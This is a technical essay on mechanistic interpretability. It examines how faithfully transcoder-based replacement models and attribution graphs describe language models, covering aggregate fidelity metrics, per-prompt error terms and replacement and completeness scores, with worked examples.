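# Local and Aggregate Faithfulness of Replacement Models for Language Models

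## What a replacement model is and what it can get wrong

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the original parts for new ones that are easier to understand. They train the new parts to imitate the old ones, then study the copy to explain the original network. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers can use it to produce a step-by-step account of how a language model arrived at a particular word.

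Such an account describes the copy, but it may not describe the original network. Researchers usually call the account faithful if it describes both. They can judge faithfulness in the aggregate, over many prompts, or locally, on the one prompt they want to explain, and the two judgments can disagree.

### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It starts by turning each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers known as the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates that vector by addition: each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. A standard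 layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and updates the stream $h$ twice:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, its attention pattern, and adds in a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

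$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. This makes each layer's contribution easy to identify. The computation inside an MLP is much harder to understand, because $\sigma$ makes the effect of any one input depend on all the others.

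### Features and sparse dictionaries

Reading an MLP neuron by neuron often fails in language models because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a network may represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. The paper showed the effect in very small networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. As the features became rarer, the toy networks began to represent more features than they had dimensions. This caused interference, since one active feature then looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference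 stays low because rare features are seldom active together.

This is still a hypothesis about how large language models work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature. But the hypothesis gave researchers something definite to look for, directions that are each active on few inputs and stand for one thing.

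The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, which together form a dictionary $D$. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that a few features have to do the work. To find out what a feature means, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for a pattern.

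An SAE describes what the activations at one place in a network contain, but not how the network computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this limitation with a feature before an MLP that is active on Polish surnames. Suppose a researcher finds that, on one prompt, this feature helps activate another feature after the MLP. That finding does not show whether the Polish feature always has this effect, or whether an English surname would have had it too, because the connection between the two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its strength changes from prompt to prompt.

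### From describing activations to imitating a layer

Their remedy was to change the training target. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and must predict the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

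Others had floated the idea before, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it and to build circuits with it, that is, maps of the features that produce a given behaviour. The gain is that the nonlinear step now sits inside the features. At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is

$$z_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the vector with which feature $j$ reads. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ does not, so the surname question has an answer in the transcoders' weights, and the answer carries over to the network to the extent that the transcoders imitate its layers well.

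In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the same researchers looked at 50 random features of each kind and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, so the change of target did not make the features harder to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model where the right answer is known, because every MLP output is by construction a sum of a few known vectors. The SAE's error at the end of training was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the transcoder learned vectors much closer to the true ones. An ordinary MLP may not have such a sparse description.

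*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features in the later layers are near copies of single neurons. These features account for roughly half of all feature activity in those layers, and they tend to reappear when training starts from a different random seed. The remaining features vary more between training runs and do not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, though many are still readable. The strongest activations of neurons are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, which weakens the case against neurons. The result also suggests that a transcoder can lower its error with features that correspond to nothing stable in the layer it imitates.

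### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder of this kind writes only to the output of the layer it reads from, and a set of them, one for each layer, gives a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work at the AI company Anthropic and mainly use another design, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature also reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of the original MLP, the encoder and decoder are

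$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. In a PLT the sum shrinks to the one term with $\ell' = \ell$. All layers of a CLT train together on a loss with two parts:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

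The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. Because tanh levels off, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to match.

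A CLT for a network of $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while PLTs need only $L$, but CLTs give shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the CLT collapsed the whole chain into features at layer 1. However, Ameisen and colleagues note that the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the CLT graph does not show. If the original network does work that way, the simpler CLT graph is wrong.

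### The replacement model and its graphs

A replacement model is the original language model with every MLP output replaced by a transcoder's reconstruction and attention left unchanged. Researchers train the transcoder on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model its inputs are already altered by its errors in earlier layers, so errors can build up. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local replacement model, which keeps attention patterns and normalization (the rescaling of the stream inside each layer) at their original values and adds back whatever the transcoder missed.

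From this they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the leftover errors and the candidate output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ shows the direct effect of one on the other. When $s$ is a feature, the edge has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, through the stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges that arrive at a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

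Their worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". No such group exists, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these feed a group of "say DAG" features and the output itself. Features active inside acronyms or after an opening N also promote this completion. The researchers grouped the features by hand. For example, they treated three features that respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts as one unit, because only the word's first letter matters here.

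The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. Because the graph treats these patterns as frozen, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved there.

They then reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the matching first-letter features, and reversing either Digital or Analytics weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph. However, reversing the group that promotes A as the second letter barely changed the output until the researchers made the intervention five times stronger. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while the group for D has six.

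### Where the copy can go wrong

Aggregate fidelity is how closely the replacement model matches the original network on average. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, run as a replacement model with no correction, chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of test prompts. We can't tell from this average whether the two models agree on a particular prompt.

Local faithfulness is how well the replacement model matches the original model on a particular prompt and along the pathway that the explanation relies on. It can be good even when the average is poor, and vice versa. It can also vary within one prompt. For example, a graph might trace the path from "Digital" almost entirely through features, while the path from "Group" starts in an error node. An explanation that relies on both paths would then be only half supported.

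A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original network. Matching outputs can't establish this. For example, a network might retrieve a familiar acronym whole, while a replacement model that lacks a feature for that acronym spells it out letter by letter, and both would produce the same token. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would diverge from the network on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have since deliberately produced mismatched mechanisms in toy models.

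There are four broad views of what would justify trusting an explanation drawn from a replacement model. The first is that average fidelity is the best guide, because a model that imitates the original network closely on varied text is less likely to mislead on any single prompt. The second is that each prompt needs its own error terms, which make the replacement model match the network exactly on that prompt and make the unexplained part explicit. The third is that researchers should change the same features in the original network and see the effects that the explanation predicted. The fourth and strictest view requires evidence that the replacement model and the network compute the answer by the same mechanism, because two different mechanisms can agree on every output that anyone has checked.

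## The case for judging a replacement model by its average fidelity

Average fidelity is the easiest to check of the proposed grounds for trusting a replacement model. Researchers run the original network and the replacement on the same large sample of text and measure how much they differ, which requires no human labels or hypothesis about a particular behaviour. If the two models stay close across patents, program code and dialogue, they would be unlikely to diverge on the one prompt someone wants to explain. A match on a single prompt is much weaker evidence, because a poor replacement also matches the original on some prompts.

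The test also covers the whole computation at once. Ameisen and colleagues call it a "hard" evaluation, since one error at any point can ruin the output. Their CLT replaces 17 MLP layers in the 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP. If each replaced layer had an independent 4% chance of changing the model's answer, only about half of the answers would stay the same, because $0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$. Real errors are not independent, but a replacement model that agrees with the original half the time may still consist of layers that are each fairly good.

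*DifFRACT* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that its transcoders for all 32 MLPs of FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model, are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The researchers ran the full replacement model on 512 prompts without error terms. Its images kept the composition, object placement and style of the originals, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The conclusion seems reasonable for a circuit that places an object in the scene, but the evidence is weaker support for an explanation of how the model draws fur.

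### How researchers measure it

Normalized reconstruction error compares activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide the squared error of a reconstruction $\hat{y}$ by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{y}$:

$$E = \frac{\sum_x \|y(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|^2}{\sum_x \|y(x) - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one no more accurate than always predicting the mean scores 1. The measure depends only on the size of the error, but a small error in a direction that determines the next token can do more harm than a large one in a direction that later layers don't use.

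KL divergence compares outputs. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the copy gives it $q(v)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the copy gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

Loss recovered starts from the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. Dunefsky and colleagues define the fidelity of a transcoder as the rise in this loss when the transcoder takes the place of its MLP. Loss recovered puts the rise on a scale that runs from a damaged model to the original:

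$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after researchers set the same activations to zero. The loss measures how well each model predicts the text, not how closely the two models' predictions match, so a replacement model can have the same average loss as the original while predicting some tokens better and others worse. The KL divergence between their predictions would reflect those differences.

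Top-token agreement is the share of prompts on which the original and replacement models give the highest probability to the same token. It is the easiest measure to understand, but it discards the most information. If the original gives 41% to one token and 40% to another, a tiny error in the replacement can reverse their order. The replacement may also lower the top token's probability from 95% to 30% without changing the agreement.

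These measures often rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes with the same L0 and found that KL divergence followed a power law in the reconstruction error. The relation broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. They also found that, at equal reconstruction error, autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest features on each input disturbed the model's predictions less than other types did. Reconstruction error is therefore a good way to track progress within one design, but it is poorly suited to choosing between designs.

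### The figures for cross-layer transcoders

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and reached a normalized error of about 11.5% with an L0 of 88. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model, has 30 million features and reached 21.7% with an L0 of 235. The Haiku CLT has nearly twice the error, even though it has three times as many features and uses more of them per token. Gao and colleagues saw a similar tendency in autoencoders. When they held the number of active features constant, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

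The 50% top-token agreement of the 18-layer model's CLT depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with a confidence below 80%, such as "coupled" after a patent fragment ending "the optical fiber 104 is optically". The confidence limit makes the test harder by removing easy tokens, on which almost any copy would agree. Requiring the original to be correct probably makes the test easier, because it removes many prompts on which several tokens are nearly tied. The 50% figure therefore does not estimate agreement on ordinary text and is not comparable with figures from unfiltered prompts.

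Within one such test, averages make replacement models easy to compare and rank them more clearly than any collection of worked examples could. Agreement rose with the size of the dictionary, and CLTs did better than PLTs. Both had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than a baseline that uses the model's own neurons and sets weak activations to zero.

Averages can also reveal shortcomings that case studies would miss. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a release of sparse dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, compares transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs in the 2-billion-parameter model. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the loss more. However, transcoders are meant to describe the MLP's computation, while these SAEs only reconstruct its output, so somewhat higher loss may be acceptable.

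### The score depends on the test

A fidelity figure means little unless the researchers state how much of the network they replaced. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports tests on ViT-B/32, an image transformer. Performance stayed near that of the original model when transcoders were used only in the late layers, but fell when they were used in all layers and at all token positions. PLTs and CLTs also behaved very similarly in these tests, so the advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for CLTs may not hold for every kind of model.

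The training objective also affects average fidelity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compare transcoders with their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. VPD splits the network's weight matrices into many simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter for each token. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than PLTs or CLTs at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the network's final output, and had trained the transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce activations layer by layer. VPD's lead disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on a range of matched objectives, although the transcoders were more prone to overfit to their training objective.

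Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders directly on the final output and checked the features with an intruder test, in which a language model sees several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and must pick out the intruder. VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. In this small model, at least, training transcoders to match the final output on average seems to have made their features harder to interpret.

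Small differences between scores also deserve caution because benchmark metrics can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of quality tests for SAEs, and found two of its metrics unfit for use at their standard settings. The others were noisier across random seeds and less able to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones than researchers had assumed.

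### How a high score can hide heavy damage

Suppose an original model has a loss of 2, its replacement has a loss of 3, and the ablated model has a loss of 13. Loss recovered is then

$$R = 1 - \frac{3-2}{13-2} = 1 - \frac{1}{11} \approx 91\%$$

Despite this high score, the copy gives the correct token, on a geometric average, only about 37% of the probability that the original gave it, because its loss is higher by 1 (using natural logarithms). The score is high mainly because the ablated model is so bad. If ablation had raised the loss only to 5, the same copy would score 67%.

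Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream at a late layer, then fed its reconstructions back into the model. The autoencoder scored 98.2% relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider the compute figure more natural, because zeroing the whole residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Neither number carries over directly to a replacement model. The autoencoder reconstructs the whole residual stream at one layer, whereas a replacement model has transcoders at every layer, each reconstructing only what one MLP adds.

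The two scales differ so much because loss falls more and more slowly as training continues. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 can take many times more compute than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, but both raise loss recovered by the same amount. Bushnaq and colleagues report losses alongside "pretraining compute recovered", the percentage of training at which the original model had the same loss as the copy. Some of their results for VPD follow.

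| Pieces kept in the decomposed model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for reference | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with less important ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute. The row with all pieces is also the least useful as an explanation, because it uses the entire decomposition for every token. Keeping only the pieces rated as relevant shortens the explanation but lowers the score to about 12%. If the ablated loss were 13, as in the example above, loss recovered for that row would be about 98%.

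Bushnaq and colleagues note that papers rarely report the compute measure, which makes methods hard to compare. Calculating it requires the original model's training curve or a good estimate of it, and comparing two models this way assumes that both used their training compute about equally well. The measure also doesn't show which abilities the copy has lost. Damage from poor reconstruction may not resemble the effect of a shorter training run, and any mean can hide rare failures.

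Defenders of sparse dictionaries can accept the low compute figures and still argue that the copy should be judged by whether its features help with later tasks, since nobody intends to use it as a language model. Gao and colleagues make the related point that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature, by giving each input its own entry, but would explain nothing. They therefore also checked whether their autoencoders contained features for known concepts, and whether simple descriptions could predict when a feature is active.

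In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give an example of this usefulness. Using transcoders for the Qwen-3 family of open models, they found features for the word "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the word and that led it to choose "an" over "a". They supported this account by changing the features and observing the model's choice of article. The reply about usefulness is persuasive, but it weakens much of the case for averages. If success on a task or in an experiment is what justifies trust, average fidelity is useful mainly for screening out bad dictionaries.

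### Dictionaries for random networks can score well too

Average scores have a further weakness as evidence about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, or used the model from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

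The SAEs for random networks were much closer to those for trained networks than to the control, both in how well they reconstructed activations and in how well a language model could explain their features. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may have a sparse structure that even a random network largely preserves. If so, an SAE could find readable features that reflect the text more than anything the network learned.

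The trained and random networks did differ in one way. In trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in random networks stayed tied to one token or a few. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. The 2026 version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim in its title to "many settings" and describes the common metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies". It recommends that researchers routinely include random networks as a baseline.

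The result does not discredit every average. Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered is meaningful only for the trained model, since a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. Unlike reconstruction error, a test of behaviour therefore requires a model that can predict text. The experiments also used SAEs and not transcoders, which have to imitate a layer's computation. But a transcoder might learn to imitate a random MLP too. A low reconstruction error would be better evidence if researchers also reported the error of the same transcoder design on a randomized copy of the network.

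### Using an average to rule out a bad decomposition

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, use a high average to defend a specific finding. They study AI agents that store facts between conversations using three operations. Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update or delete a memory or make no change, and Read answers a question from the stored facts. Mao and colleagues made attribution graphs for each operation in Qwen-3 models of four sizes. They then switched off ten features that recurred in the graphs, measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed, and compared this with the effect of switching off random features in the same layers.

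In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.259 for Manage but only 0.004 for Write and 0.012 for Read, neither distinguishable from zero. In the 4-billion-parameter model, all three operations showed a clear effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts.

Another possible explanation is that the smallest model's transcoders missed the features for Write and Read. Mao and colleagues reject it because the replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts, with a mean KL divergence of 0.0004. They tested 50 prompts per operation, so the two models agreed on 148 of 150. Even if both mismatches came from the same operation, agreement there would be 96%, so the high average rules out frequent mismatches on any one operation.

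The inference still depends on several assumptions. The first is that the test left out the error terms, since with them included the two models would agree however poor the transcoders were. Mao and colleagues' description of the test does not mention error terms. A KL divergence so close to zero could come from very predictable prompts, or from a test that included the error terms, in which case the two models would differ only by rounding error.

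The prompts must also be hard enough that a bad transcoder would fail. Each one ends with the opening of a fixed data format, so the next token begins the content. In Manage, that token is a choice between four commands. In Write, the prompt already supplies the word "User", which narrows the options for what follows. In Read, the answer is usually somewhere in the prompt, and attention, which the replacement model leaves unchanged, may copy much of it without the MLPs. A simple control would be to replace every MLP output with its average value and count how often the top token stays the same. If agreement remained high, the 98.7% agreement would be little evidence that the transcoders are good.

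Finally, the features for an operation must be concentrated enough for the experiment to find them. A transcoder could reproduce the right output but spread the extraction of facts across hundreds of features, so that switching off ten might have no visible effect. Mao and colleagues found that the smallest model's Write and Read features were spread over ten layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect for Write grew from 0.224 to 0.358 when they switched off 100 features instead of ten. They report this comparison for the three larger models but not for the smallest, where it would bear most directly on their claim.

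Other results in the paper support the conclusion better than the agreement rate does. The 14-billion-parameter model uses the same low-L0 type of transcoder as the smallest model, and Write has a clear effect of 0.351 in it, so that type of transcoder can capture the operation. The researchers also repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, another family of open models, with transcoders from a different source. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the effect was 0.27 for Manage, 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read. A flaw in one set of transcoders would not explain the same pattern in both families, though small models might be harder to decompose in general.

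## The case for adding error terms to each prompt

With the largest 18-layer CLT, the uncorrected replacement model and the original choose different tokens on about half of the test prompts. On those prompts, tracing the replacement model's steps would explain an answer that the original never gave. Supporters of error terms therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt by adding back what the transcoders missed.

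Adding error terms stops errors in early layers from distorting later ones, so the features in the explanation respond to the original network's activations on that prompt. Each error term belongs to one layer and one token, so researchers can locate what the features leave unexplained and estimate how much each error affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues list error nodes among the differences between their graphs and earlier circuits built from transcoders.

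### Building a local replacement model

Researchers first run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP.

The local replacement model also freezes attention patterns. Each head computes its pattern from queries and keys (QK), and transforms the information it moves with its output and value matrices (OV). Once the pattern is fixed, only the OV part remains, and it is linear. For example, if a head at the last position gave "Digital" 70% of its attention, the local replacement model always multiplies that head's contribution from "Digital" by 0.7, even if the rest of the computation changes. It also freezes normalization by dividing the stream by the recorded number, where the original network divides by a measure of the stream's current size.

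Next, they put the CLT in place of the MLPs. Finally, they calculate what the CLT missed at each layer $\ell$ and token position $c$:

$$\epsilon_c^\ell = y_c^\ell - \hat{y}_c^\ell$$

The error term is $\epsilon = y - \hat{y}$, where $y$ is the recorded MLP output and $\hat{y}$ is the CLT's reconstruction from the recorded inputs. The local replacement model adds $\epsilon$ to the reconstruction as a constant. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a ten-token prompt needs 170 error vectors.

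The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that transcoders and the OV parts of attention form a strictly linear graph for a given input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who introduce *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, explain that one backward pass through a linear graph gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on a chosen feature. Earlier methods either switched off every feature in turn, which is slow, or estimated the effects from gradients, which is less accurate. The effects are exact for the local replacement model, with its attention frozen, but may differ from those in the original network.

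### Why an exact match is not evidence

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model produces the same layer outputs and logits as the original model. Both models start from the same token embeddings, and frozen attention gives the same result in both, so the first transcoder receives the same input as the first MLP. The transcoder's reconstruction plus the error term equals the MLP's output, so the next layer also receives the same input, and so on to the last layer.

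This argument holds even if the transcoders are poor. If every feature were inactive, the reconstruction would be zero and the error would be the whole MLP output. The match would still be exact, but the graph would explain nothing about the MLPs. An exact match therefore shows only that the researchers did the arithmetic correctly.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a complicated function at one chosen point and diverges from it further away. The comparison is helpful, but the usual Taylor approximation gives a stronger guarantee because it also matches the function's slope there.

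The function $x^2$ has value 9 and slope 6 at $x = 3$, so its Taylor approximation there is $9 + 6(x-3)$. A bad copy, $-5x$, gives $-15$ at that point. Adding a constant error term of 24 makes the copy exactly right at $x = 3$ but leaves its slope at $-5$. At $x = 3.1$, the true function rises to 9.61 and the Taylor approximation gives 9.60, but the corrected copy falls to 8.5.

The slope matters because an attribution graph describes what depends on what. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features do not match how an MLP responds to small changes, which suggests that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. Researchers can look for it by changing features in the original network and comparing the effects.

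### Measuring how much comes from errors

Since the match is guaranteed, the useful question is how much of the output depends on the error terms. The answer starts with the edges of the attribution graph. Leaving out token positions for simplicity, the edge from a CLT feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, e_t$$

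where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector with which $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ is the linear map from one point in the stream to the other, through the stream itself and any frozen attention heads on the way. The edge from an error node is simply $\epsilon^{\top} J\, e_t$.

Error nodes have no incoming edges because the local replacement model treats each error as a constant. In the original network, though, whatever the transcoder missed was computed from the prompt. Causes therefore can't be traced back past an error node in the graph, and anything that influenced the output only through that error is missing from the explanation.

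Most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so the direct edges are not enough. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}$$

Each entry of this normalized matrix $A$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and the influence matrix $B$ adds up paths of every length:

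$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, researchers average the tokens' rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

Every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of this influence that starts at tokens:

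$$S_{\text{rep}} = \frac{\text{influence from tokens}}{\text{influence from tokens} + \text{influence from errors}}$$

The completeness score looks at each feature and output node separately. It takes the share of the node's direct input that does not come from errors, then averages these shares, with more weight on nodes that have more influence $I_n$ on the output:

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{\sum_n I_n\left(1 - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{errors}} A_{ni}\right)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

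### A worked example

Suppose a graph has one token, two features and two error nodes. Feature F1 gets all its input from the token. Feature F2 gets 0.6 of its input from F1 and 0.4 from error E1. The output gets 0.5 of its input from F2, 0.3 from F1 and 0.2 from error E2.

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of direct input not from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 | no input |
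| F1 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| E1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | no input |
| E2 | 0.2 | no input |
| Output | 1 by definition | 0.8 |

The two scores are

$$S_{\text{rep}} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2} = 0.60$$

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 0.5 + 1} = \frac{1.7}{2.1} \approx 0.81$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts an error only at the node the error enters directly. The replacement score also counts the error's effect on everything further along the path.

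Neither score measures the routes to the output separately. Of the 0.5 that reaches the output through F2, 0.3 comes from the token and 0.2 from E1, so the graph traces 60% of that contribution back to the prompt. It traces all of what arrives directly from F1. A researcher can therefore use the graph to fully trace an explanation in which the token activates F1 and F1 promotes the output, but if the explanation relies on F2, the source of 40% of that feature's input is unknown.

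A second graph can have nearly the same scores but a different weakness. Suppose F2 now gets all its input from F1, and the output gets 0.3 from F2, 0.3 from F1 and 0.4 from E2. The replacement score is still 0.60, and completeness is $1.5/1.9 \approx 0.79$. Both routes through features lead entirely back to the token, and all the unexplained influence enters at the output. Reporting the traced share of each important feature would distinguish the two graphs, and researchers can read each share from that feature's row of $B$.

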